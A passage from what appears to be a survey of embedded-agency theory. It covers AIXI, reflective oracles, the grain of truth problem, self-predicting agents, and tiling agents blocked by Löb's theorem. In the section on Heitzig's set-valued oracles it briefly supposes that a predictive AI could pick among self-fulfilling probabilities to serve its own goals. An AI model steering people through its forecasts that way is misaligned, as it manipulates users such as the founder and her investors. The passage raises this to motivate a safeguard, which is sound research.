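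The same critic also argued that reflection helps define what a general theory should be about. An agent that can rewrite itself will keep some of its features and discard others, so knowing which features matter in the long run requires knowing which would survive the agent's own revisions. Wyeth preferred to work on narrower problems such as trust, and suspected that building a self-improving system may take very little theory. The critic's test does not apply to *E. coli*, because natural selection does all the revising. But when an agent revises itself, the features that last depend on how it sees itself, so a theory that leaves out self-models could not predict them.

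## AIXI: an ideal agent that cannot model itself

In 2000, Marcus Hutter published AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. At the opposite extreme from *E. coli*, AIXI has unlimited memory and computing time, starts with every computable world as a hypothesis, and plans without end. Nobody can build it, but theorists compare real agents to it.

AIXI is also the clearest example of an agent that fails because of self-reference. It can learn to predict any computable world, but none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains another AIXI.

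### How AIXI learns and chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step t the agent sends an action aₜ and gets back a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. AIXI does not know how its actions lead to percepts, so it considers every environment ν that a program could implement. Each one starts with the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each weight by the probability that ν gave to that percept, and rescales. Its forecast ξ is the weighted average of all the environments' forecasts, given the history h so far and the next action a:

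ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a)

Suppose a light either flashes or stays dark at each step. One program treats the flashes as tosses of a fair coin. Another predicts a flash exactly at the prime-numbered steps. This prime program is 10 bits longer, so it starts with about a thousandth of the coin program's weight. Each correct prediction by the prime program halves the coin program's relative weight. If all its predictions are correct, the two programs have equal weight after ten steps, and the prime program has about a thousand times the coin program's weight after twenty.

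If the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the total error over an infinite future stays below a bound proportional to the length of the true environment's program. The guarantee covers only the consequences of actions AIXI takes, so AIXI can stay wrong forever about actions it never tries.

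To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to some distant step m, which it lets grow without limit:

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) ξ(eₜ … eₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ)

The maxima are over the actions from aₜ to aₘ, the sums are over the percepts, and the discount factors γ shrink later rewards so that the total stays finite. AIXI maximizes over actions because it chooses them, and averages over percepts, which it cannot control. It therefore treats its later actions as decisions it will make correctly rather than as events to predict.

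### Why AIXI lies outside its own hypotheses

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's forecasts exactly. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program at every step, checks whether AIXI assigns a higher probability to a flash or to darkness, and produces the other. As with `contrary`, making the prediction causes it to fail. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would have to learn to predict it, but AIXI would never assign the actual next percept a probability above one half. So no such program exists. By the same argument, no program can learn to predict every computable environment.

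Hutter's set of hypotheses is slightly wider than the set of computable environments. It includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, printing higher and higher estimates without ever showing how close they are to the true values. The forecast ξ belongs to this wider set, since a program can approximate a weighted average by approximating its terms. AIXI's choices fall outside the set because they depend on which of two actions is worth more, and when estimates can only rise, the lower one may still overtake the higher. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that an environment containing an AIXI is not among AIXI's hypotheses.

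AIXI's inability to model itself causes no problems when it is the only agent in a computable world, because it chooses its own actions and needs no hypothesis about where they come from. Problems arise when its environment contains another agent as powerful as itself.

### The grain of truth problem

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are AIXIs, each faces an environment made up of the game and the other AIXI. That environment has a weight of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The players might still predict each other well, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees it.

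Game theorists met the problem before AIXI existed. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if the players in an endlessly repeated game learn by Bayes' rule and always take the action that looks best to them, they will end up close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires a grain of truth, which means that each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose priors give some weight to every strategy in the set.

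*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One set of strategies contains "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for each t, plus the version that never defects first. If a player believes the opponent uses a strategy from this set, the player's best reply is also in the set, so the set has a grain of truth. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is a more complicated strategy outside the larger set.

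Adding the missing strategy doesn't help. Adding Alice's best reply to Bob's list of possibilities changes Bob's beliefs, and therefore his best reply. That reply may be missing from Alice's list, and adding it changes her best reply again. Simulation fails too, because Alice would have to simulate Bob simulating Alice, without end. The players need a set of strategies that is already a fixed point of this process.

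### Which failures come from self-reference

AIXI is the formal counterpart of Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, Alexei, and MIRI researchers have criticised it for everything that separates Alexei from the world. Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) examines which of these criticisms belong together.

One example is Nate Soares's Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes and gives each agent one. An agent could crack the box and take all ten by doing a very long computation, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI could not cope, because it does not represent its own thinking as something that happens in hardware. Wyeth finds the example weak, because a practical approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs would learn that some of them coincide with heat, just as it learns any other regularity.

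Wyeth thinks the example works better if overheating makes the hardware take actions the agent did not intend. In a similar case that Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its later actions and never predicts them. To avoid this, the robot only needs a forecast of its own behaviour that experience can correct, which involves no paradox.

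AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. Wyeth no longer expects to learn much directly from the theory of AIXI about agents with limited computing power, which could benefit from such tools.

*E. coli* has limited computing power and unreliable parts, so a general theory of agency has to deal with both. The grain of truth problem arises only for agents that reason about others as capable as themselves.

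### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers no program could compute. An oracle that answers questions only about ordinary programs doesn't solve AIXI's problem, because an agent that uses it is no longer an ordinary program. A stronger oracle could answer questions about that agent, but agents using the stronger oracle would need an even stronger one to model themselves. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this endless series with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

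A query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. It asks: when T runs on x, is the probability that it outputs 1 greater than p? The program can toss coins and consult the oracle while it runs. The oracle has to obey two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is "yes".
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is "no".

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random with some fixed probability. These cases arise when the true probability is exactly p, and can also arise when T may run forever without output.

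We can write a program designed to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Kleene's theorem guarantees that the program can refer to its own code. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. If q is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The answer must then always be "yes", which makes q equal to 1.
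2. If q is greater than 1/2, the program outputs 0 more than half the time. The answer must then always be "no", which makes q equal to 0.
3. If q is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow any answer, including a coin toss.

Only the coin toss is consistent, because the program can contradict any single answer but not the probability of each answer. If the threshold is 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives a "yes" with probability 0.7, and the program outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time.

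We still need to show that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. A candidate oracle is a list that gives the probability of a "yes" for every query. Each candidate determines how every program would behave with it, and therefore which answers the rules would allow. For each query, the rules allow only "yes", only "no", or any probability of "yes". Each candidate therefore has a set of corrected candidates, which are those that give only the allowed answers. A reflective oracle is a candidate that belongs to its own set of corrections.

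A graph can show this for the contradicting program, with the candidate's q on the horizontal axis and the corrected q on the vertical axis. The corrected q is 1 below the midpoint and 0 above it. Any value is allowed at the midpoint, so a vertical line joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal, where the two values are equal, at 1/2. If the oracle had to answer "yes" or "no" with certainty, the graph would jump over the diagonal. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees a crossing for all queries at once.

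### Putting the agent inside its own hypotheses

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to build a version of AIXI that belongs to its own set of hypotheses. The construction has four steps:

1. The hypotheses are all programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle. If a program might run for ever, the oracle's answers settle how to divide the missing probability among the possible outputs, so that every program yields a complete forecast.
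2. An agent can find out any program's forecast without running the program. It asks whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions locate it to within a thousandth.
3. The weighted average of all these forecasts is something that a program with the oracle can compute. To rescale the weights, the program needs its own earlier forecasts, and it gets them by asking the oracle about its own code. It never runs a copy of itself, so there is no regress.
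4. To choose between actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5 the probability is 0.6, so the answer is "yes" and the agent takes α.

The last step allows AIXI to be included among its own hypotheses, because the oracle can compare two values that could not be compared by approximating them from below. If the values are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random, in which case the agent also acts at random. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is a program with access to the oracle. A world that contains several of these agents is also such a program, and each agent assigns it a positive prior probability.

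Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses for each answer, and the guesses converge to the right one, although nobody can tell when a guess has become good. The program works through partial oracles, which cover only the first k queries and give each probability as a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those queries for k steps, checks that no rule has failed so far, and extends the partial oracle to the next query. If no extension works, it backtracks. It can backtrack only finitely often at each level, so the guesses for every answer eventually converge.

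A reflective oracle is therefore less powerful than it seems. It cannot determine which programs eventually halt, because a program with access to that information could compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. The original AIXI is not even limit computable, so the version that can reason about agents as powerful as itself is easier to approximate in this respect.

### What the theorems prove about play

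Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, rebuilt these results with fuller proofs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They concede that the 2016 version had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

The theorems' conclusions depend on how much the players know. If the players know the game and each other's strategies, there is a Nash equilibrium in which every strategy is computable with the oracle. Each strategy is a best reply to the others, even in situations that never come up in play.

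Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players with the oracle know the game but not each other's strategies, and play it repeatedly, they almost surely come to play nearly as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with impatient players, this means choosing sides at random with roughly equal probability, which is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best action that involves no randomness. The result also gives a reason to expect Nash equilibria at all. A player who has seen an opponent mostly choose rock would naturally choose paper, regardless of the equilibrium, and only a long history of mutual learning removes such opportunities.

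Older theorems seemed to exclude a result like this. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. One of them, purity, requires that for every random strategy the set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the random strategy would choose with more than some fixed probability. The set of strategies computable with the oracle lacks this property. Wyeth and colleagues show this by using Cantor's diagonal argument again, this time as part of the solution. They list all programs and define a strategy that, at step t, does the opposite of what the t-th program would probably do. Every deterministic program on the list therefore takes at least one action that this strategy never takes.

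Another objection, from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that if one adds a tiny random amount to every payoff, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players of matching pennies never randomise. Then either they fail to predict each other or one of them fails to exploit a correct prediction. Wyeth and colleagues answer that the added amounts would have to be arbitrary real numbers, which their set of games excludes. The oracle can also choose how to complete the forecasts of non-halting programs so that the two values are exactly equal. The answer is valid, but it means that the players randomise because the oracle they share has adjusted their beliefs until they are indifferent between the two actions.

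Bayesian players who don't know the game can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats α, α, β forever and the other always plays α. The player who wants a match wins two thirds of the time. Either player could win every round by adapting to the other, but each has a prior belief that any departure from its routine will very probably lead to zero reward forever, so neither ever tests it. A Bayesian agent alone in an unknown world can be trapped in the same way, so self-reference isn't the cause.

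Thompson sampling avoids the trap. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. The randomness makes the agent explore. Leike and colleagues showed that if all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best reply tends to 1. The players learn nothing reliable about situations that never arise, so this equilibrium is weaker than the one between fully informed players.

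Such agents can also converge to a bad outcome. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike points out that two of them may defect forever in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since this too is a Nash equilibrium. The result depends on their priors and on chance.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can model its equals, but it still plans its own later actions instead of predicting them. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps a second weighted average, over the policies it might be following. It searches for the best action only at the present step, and values each option by assuming it will then behave as this self-model predicts. The design idealises a common machine-learning method, in which a program trains a network to imitate the results of a computationally intensive search so that it can search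 less later. Wyeth and colleagues liken Self-AIXI to people, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Catt and colleagues needed Self-AIXI's own policy to be in the set of policies it considers, but they had no example of a set for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues proved that it holds for the set of policies computable with a reflective oracle.

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI forecasts a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, with no separate model of itself. With a reflective oracle, these forecasts agree up to a constant factor with those made from separate models of the agent and the world, so the choice matters less than one might expect. An agent that starts by treating itself as separate from the world can roughly learn that it isn't, and one that starts without this separation can learn it.

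The cleaning robot benefits from either design. After enough experience, it predicts that its actions will go wrong in radioactive rooms and counts this against entering them. But if a fault always swaps two actions, the agent still selects the action it wants performed, and so performs the other one instead. Wyeth had earlier designed an agent that corrects for such swaps.

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, developed the same idea independently and on a larger scale. Their agents consider "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together. An agent's own action then becomes evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents that resemble it. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and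 the cooperator gets 0. If the agent expects the copy to make the same choice with probability m, its expected score is 3m for cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) for defecting, so cooperation is better when m exceeds 5/7. An agent following standard game theory would take the copy's choice as given and defect.

Such agents need not converge to a Nash equilibrium. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, they converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a prior that favours short programs always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, because describing one program used twice takes less space than describing two different programs. Philosophers still dispute whether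 it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about the environment, and the proof doesn't settle this.

To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extended reflective oracles to universes and also built an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about individual programs, while the inductor's oracle answers whether the weighted average over programs gives the next bit b a probability greater than p after history h. Because the average includes programs that consult this same oracle, the oracle's existence again depends on a fixed point, which they prove exists.

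The inductor leaves out the probability that a program never produces an output, whereas a reflective oracle assigns that probability arbitrarily. In exchange, all agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so the agents plan a growing number of steps ahead with a shrinking error.

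| Agent | What it forecasts | How far it plans | Is it among its own hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | Without limit | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts | Without limit | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and, separately, its own actions | One step | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts in one sequence | One step | Yes |
| Agents with the Reflective Universal Inductor | Actions and percepts in one sequence | A growing number of steps | Yes, if they approximate |

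### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its own actions faces a problem that AIXI never had. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to get from one island to another but would rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, though once in the water it could either swim across or let itself sink. It should obviously jump in and swim.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. Suppose also that the agent's self-model gives a probability of 0.4 to swimming once it is in the water. Jumping then looks worth 0.4, so the agent stays. Had it jumped, it would have compared swimming with sinking and swum. Its self-model is wrong, but it never jumps and so never finds out. A grain of truth doesn't help, because the agent predicts what it actually does, which is stay on the island, with perfect accuracy.

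AIXI would jump, because it assumes it will take the better of the two later actions. But suppose the water is radioactive and the command to swim fails 60% of the time. Then 0.4 is the right estimate of the chance that the agent swims, and it should stay. AIXI would jump and probably drown. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent. An agent that assumes it will choose well later cannot allow for its choices being corrupted, but an agent that allows for this may distrust itself without reason.

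Wyeth's post also contained a theorem meant to establish how much self-trust is enough. It stated that an agent behaves almost optimally if δ is small enough and the agent's forecast gives every outcome at least 1 − δ times its true probability under the agent's actual policy and the actual environment. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it never takes, and doubts that it is true as stated.

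The islands example shows why. The agent's policy is to stay, so nearly all of its forecast can be a correct prediction that it stays. Its prediction about what happens after a jump comes entirely from the remaining δ. Even if δ is one in a million, that part can contain only worlds where the agent usually sinks. The agent then stays and gets half the reward it could, even though it predicts its own actions almost perfectly.

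Planning a few more steps ahead does not solve the problem in general. An agent that plans two steps ahead would jump, but not if the swim were longer, with a chance to sink at every stroke. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of steps, there is a computable environment and a version of the prior with which such an agent never converges to the best response to its own forecasts. This refuted a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that Self-AIXI would converge in all but exotic cases. Agents whose planning horizon grows without limit do converge, but they do so by treating more and more of their future actions as decisions they can rely on.

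### Many fixed points

Unlike the program that contradicts the oracle, a program that agrees with it doesn't force a single answer. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". An oracle that always answers "yes" is correct, as is one that always answers "no" or one that tosses a fair coin. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour any of them.

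Reflective oracles can differ enormously. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior leads to only one Reflective Universal Inductor. In a game, choosing an oracle can amount to choosing an equilibrium. Wyeth suggested that agents playing against copies of themselves should have a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but had not yet studied what it would be like.

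All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption seems more natural for one agent that predicts itself. For several independent agents, it presupposes coordination, which is much of what a theory of their interaction should explain.

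Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, addresses the same problem for AI systems that only make predictions. A founder asks such a system how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the system announced 0.1, that would become the correct probability, and the same is true of 0.9 and, less stably, 0.8. The question gives no basis for choosing among these numbers, so by reporting one, the system makes a decision about the founder's future. A capable system could learn to use this freedom for its own goals.

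Heitzig therefore proposes that the system report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted any part of it as their own estimate. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest such set, so the system doesn't have to choose between sets. To build it, one starts with the probabilities that could result if the system gave no answer, adds those that could result if it announced that set, and repeats the step with each enlarged set.

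Suppose the founder's chance without any answer is 0.3. Announcing 0.3 lowers the chance a little, announcing the lower figure lowers it further, and the process ends at 0.1. If answers must be intervals and the reactions are suitably regular, the report is "between 0.1 and 0.3". It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although either would be correct if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes all such values, whose interval here would cover at least 0.1 to 0.9.

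This works for a system that only informs people, but not directly for AIXI, which needs a single number to compare its actions. An agent with a range of probabilities needs another rule to decide how to act, so the problem of choosing a fixed point would become the problem of choosing that rule.

### The price in computing

Limit computability sets no bound on how long an answer takes. Before ruling any out, the search has about 10³⁰ partial oracles to consider for the first ten queries alone, and a useful agent would need answers to far more queries. Wyeth acknowledges the risk that a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing is a "theory of nothing", since any agent inside a limited universe is itself limited. Wyeth responds that some problems of embeddedness, such as corrupted actions, have nothing to do with computing limits, so it makes sense to solve them separately.

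This record counts against the view that self-reference is the only obstacle to a general theory of agency. Theorists have had a solution to the grain of truth problem since 2016, but no general theory followed. They still lack an account of agents with limited computing power, which a theory of bacteria would also need. A defender of the view could reply that the solution works only because it assumes unlimited computing power. People manage with a few layers of reasoning about each other, and deciding where to stop is itself a problem of reflection. Wyeth and colleagues regard reflective oracles as one possible model of how such reasoning ends, but the model does not specify where an agent with limited time should stop.

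## Tiling agents: trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A reflective oracle lets one agent look up what another will do. An agent that designs a better successor cannot rely on looking up its actions, because the successor will sometimes find actions the designer never thought of. The designer has to decide whether to trust the successor based on what it knows about how the successor reasons.

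Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff posed this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design "tiles" if an agent that has it is willing to build, or turn into, another agent with the same design, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. Their agents act only on what they can prove. This makes the problem exact, but it also means that such an agent cannot approve a successor that reasons just as it does.

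### Trust without prediction

The reference article *Vingean reflection* discusses reasoning about a mind, possibly one's own, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of depicting characters smarter than their author. The article uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well themselves, but they had good reason to expect strong play because they knew how the program searched through possible games.

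Fallenstein and Nate Soares require theories of self-improvement to let an agent reason about smarter successors in abstract terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents their work, explains that an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Expected utility theory does not allow for this abstract reasoning, because an ideal expected-utility agent evaluates a possible successor by computing what it would do in every situation it might face. Reflective oracles have the same defect.

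Formal proofs are more suitable because one can prove something about all of a program's outputs without running it. In tiling theory, an agent can therefore conclude that a tank will not overflow whatever its successor does, without knowing which valve the successor will open. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to act only on proofs, but they used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

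The problem of trusting a successor also arises for an agent that never builds one. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment. Any plan that relies on the agent's future decisions therefore requires some trust in the future self that will make them.

### The obstacle, line by line

Suppose a program, the parent, runs a chemical plant, and its goal G is that a certain tank never overflows. It reasons in a formal system T that includes Peano arithmetic, and it takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to hand the plant over to a faster program, the successor, which uses the same rule and the same T.

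Let x stand for "the successor takes this particular action", and let P be the sentence x → G. As before, □P means that T proves P.

1. The parent reads the successor's code and sees that the successor acts only on proofs. It can therefore prove x → □P.
2. To approve the action, the parent has to prove P itself.
3. It could do so if it could prove □P → P. From x it would get □P, from □P it would get P, and from P and x together it would get G.
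4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if T already proves P.

The parent can therefore approve only the successor's actions that it could have proved safe without relying on the successor's check. It knows that the successor will have a proof that an action is safe, but it cannot conclude from this that the action is safe. If the parent looked for all the proofs itself, the successor could never do anything that the parent had not already worked out.

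The difficulty can remain even if the parent has no doubts about the successor's code and T is perfectly reliable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes milder cases without a handover of control. Suppose an assistant that only proves theorems reports a proof of A, and the parent is allowed to act if A is true. The parent has to check the proof line by line before acting, although it already knows how the check will turn out. It may also have a short proof that a proof of A exists, but that proof of A may be too long for any computer to write down.

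One could let the parent act on "A is provable" as well as on A. This covers both cases, but it doesn't cover a parent that proves only "either A is true or A is provable", and it doesn't cover general statements. The parent may prove that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are each provable, yet be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n.

Weaver shows that no consistent system of this strength can always take that last step. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T". T can prove that every A(n) is provable. If n encodes no such proof, T can prove A(n) by a finite check. If n encodes one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent.

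### Three generations

An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every sentence P, the axiom that if T₀ proves P, then P. Let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way.

| Agent | Its system | What it can prove about a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | T₂ | Whatever T₁ proves is true |
| Parent | T₁ | Whatever T₀ proves is true |
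| Child | T₀ | Nothing of the kind for T₀ itself |

The grandparent can build the parent. It knows that the parent will act only if T₁ proves the action safe, and its own axioms let it conclude that any such action is safe. The parent can build the child for the same reason. The child can run the plant, but it cannot approve another agent that uses T₀, only agents that use weaker systems.

Starting higher makes the chain longer. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of descendants before they reach T₀. Logicians can also define systems above all the numbered ones, but an agent at that level has to pick a particular numbered system for a descendant, and the chain from there down to T₀ is finite.

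The losses can add up, even though running a chemical plant hardly calls for exotic axioms. An agent that relies on its own later decisions can use up a level each time, so one that reconsiders its plan every millisecond needs about 30 billion levels a year. It is also odd that descendants with faster hardware and more experience must believe less than their ancestors did.

### A button that nobody presses

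An endless chain of systems, each proving the next one sound, would avoid the countdown. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky used a puzzle called the procrastination paradox to present a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains.

An endless series of agents, one for each minute, shares a button that one of them has to press. Agent n, which reasons in system Tₙ, waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and presses it otherwise. It knows that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, agent n can conclude that someone after it will press the button in either case, so it waits. Every agent reasons this way, so nobody presses the button. Each agent has then proved something false, so the systems cannot all be sound.

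Such systems can still be consistent, but they are then true only of nonstandard numbers. These obey the usual axioms but include "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). There, "someone will press the button" can be true because an agent presses it after a nonstandard number of minutes, which no clock will ever reach.

Fallenstein found that an endless chain of sound systems is possible if each system proves only that the next is consistent. One such chain takes Tₙ to be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If set theory is consistent, no n encodes such a proof. Tₙ can prove this for its own n by a finite check, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The chain therefore never ends, but no system in it can prove that the chain never ends.

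An agent can trust a consistent successor's proof that the tank never overflows. If the tank were going to overflow in a fully specified model of the plant, it would do so at some definite step, and a long enough calculation would prove it. A system that also proved "the tank never overflows" would be inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to anything that must never happen, but not to things that must happen eventually, such as someone pressing the button.

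### An unspecified number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a repair that they called parametric polymorphism, after the programming practice of writing one function that works for many types of input. All generations use the same system T, which contains a symbol κ for some whole number that nobody specifies. A simple version has this rule for every statement φ about κ:

if T proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).

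The agents now act on a proof that the tank is safe for the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, suppose the parent's action is safe for one step, after which the successor takes over. The successor will act only if T proves that the tank is safe for κ steps from then on. From this, the rule lets the parent conclude that the tank is safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. Adding the parent's own step gives the κ steps the parent needed.

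The system is sound for every ordinary value of κ. At κ = 0 the rule has no effect, so everything that T proves holds there. That makes the rule correct at κ = 1, which makes it correct at κ = 2, and so on. An outside observer can conclude that the tank will never overflow, but the agents cannot, because T does not even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it did, T could use the rule to prove its own consistency.

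The repair also does little to help agents achieve goals. If the agents have to finish a batch of chemicals within κ steps, the parent cannot leave the work to its successor, because κ might be 0. This prevents procrastination but also rules out sensible delay.

Weaver's own repair combines a similar countdown with a different notion of proof. It adds a predicate, "assertible", which means that a perfect justification for a statement exists, whether or not a fixed system can produce it. In Weaver's logic, A implies that A is assertible, but A's being assertible does not always imply A. The logic also does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" causes no contradiction, and the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. An agent that may act on "A is assertible" whenever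 it may act on A can trust its theorem-proving assistant and handle the other milder cases.

A successor that acts for itself remains harder, because the parent must approve all its future judgements at once. In Weaver's construction, the parent acts if it can prove that G will be assertible κ₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that … G". Its successor has to prove this for κ₂, which is κ₁ − 1. The successor's proof gives the parent one extra "it is assertible that", which brings the total to κ₁. For an endless line of agents, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on have to decrease for ever, which ordinary whole numbers cannot do. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has any standard solution in its present form.

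### Probabilities in place of truth

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent system of this kind cannot define truth for its own language, because it could then express the paradoxical "This sentence is not true". Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to get around this using probabilities, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

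The agent gives every sentence φ a probability Pr(φ), and its language can express statements about Pr itself. It knows its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. If Pr(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

Let L be the sentence "Pr(L) is less than 1/2". If Pr(L) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that Pr(L) is below 1/2 and therefore certain of L, so Pr(L) would be 1. If Pr(L) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that L is false, so Pr(L) would be 0. Only 1/2 is stable, because at that value the agent cannot tell whether Pr(L) is slightly below 1/2 and can give L an even chance. The coin toss in the reflective oracle works the same way. The proof that suitable probabilities exist for all sentences at once also uses a fixed-point theorem, which does not provide a way to compute them.

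Nonstandard numbers appear here too. Let H be "Pr(H) is less than 1". If H were true, the agent would be certain of it, so Pr(H) would be 1, which contradicts H. Pr(H) must therefore be 1, which makes H false even though the agent is certain of it. The agent is also certain that Pr(H) is above every ordinary number less than 1, such as 0.99, so it believes that Pr(H) falls short of 1 by an infinitely small amount.

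Knowing one's own probabilities is also different from trusting them. If the agent conditions on its giving L a probability of at least 1/2, then L is false, so its conditional probability for L must be 0. An agent that fully trusted its own judgement would instead give L a conditional probability of at least 1/2. The 2013 result gives an agent a workable way to talk about its beliefs, but an agent choosing a successor also needs grounds for thinking that the successor's beliefs will be good.

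### Tiling without proofs

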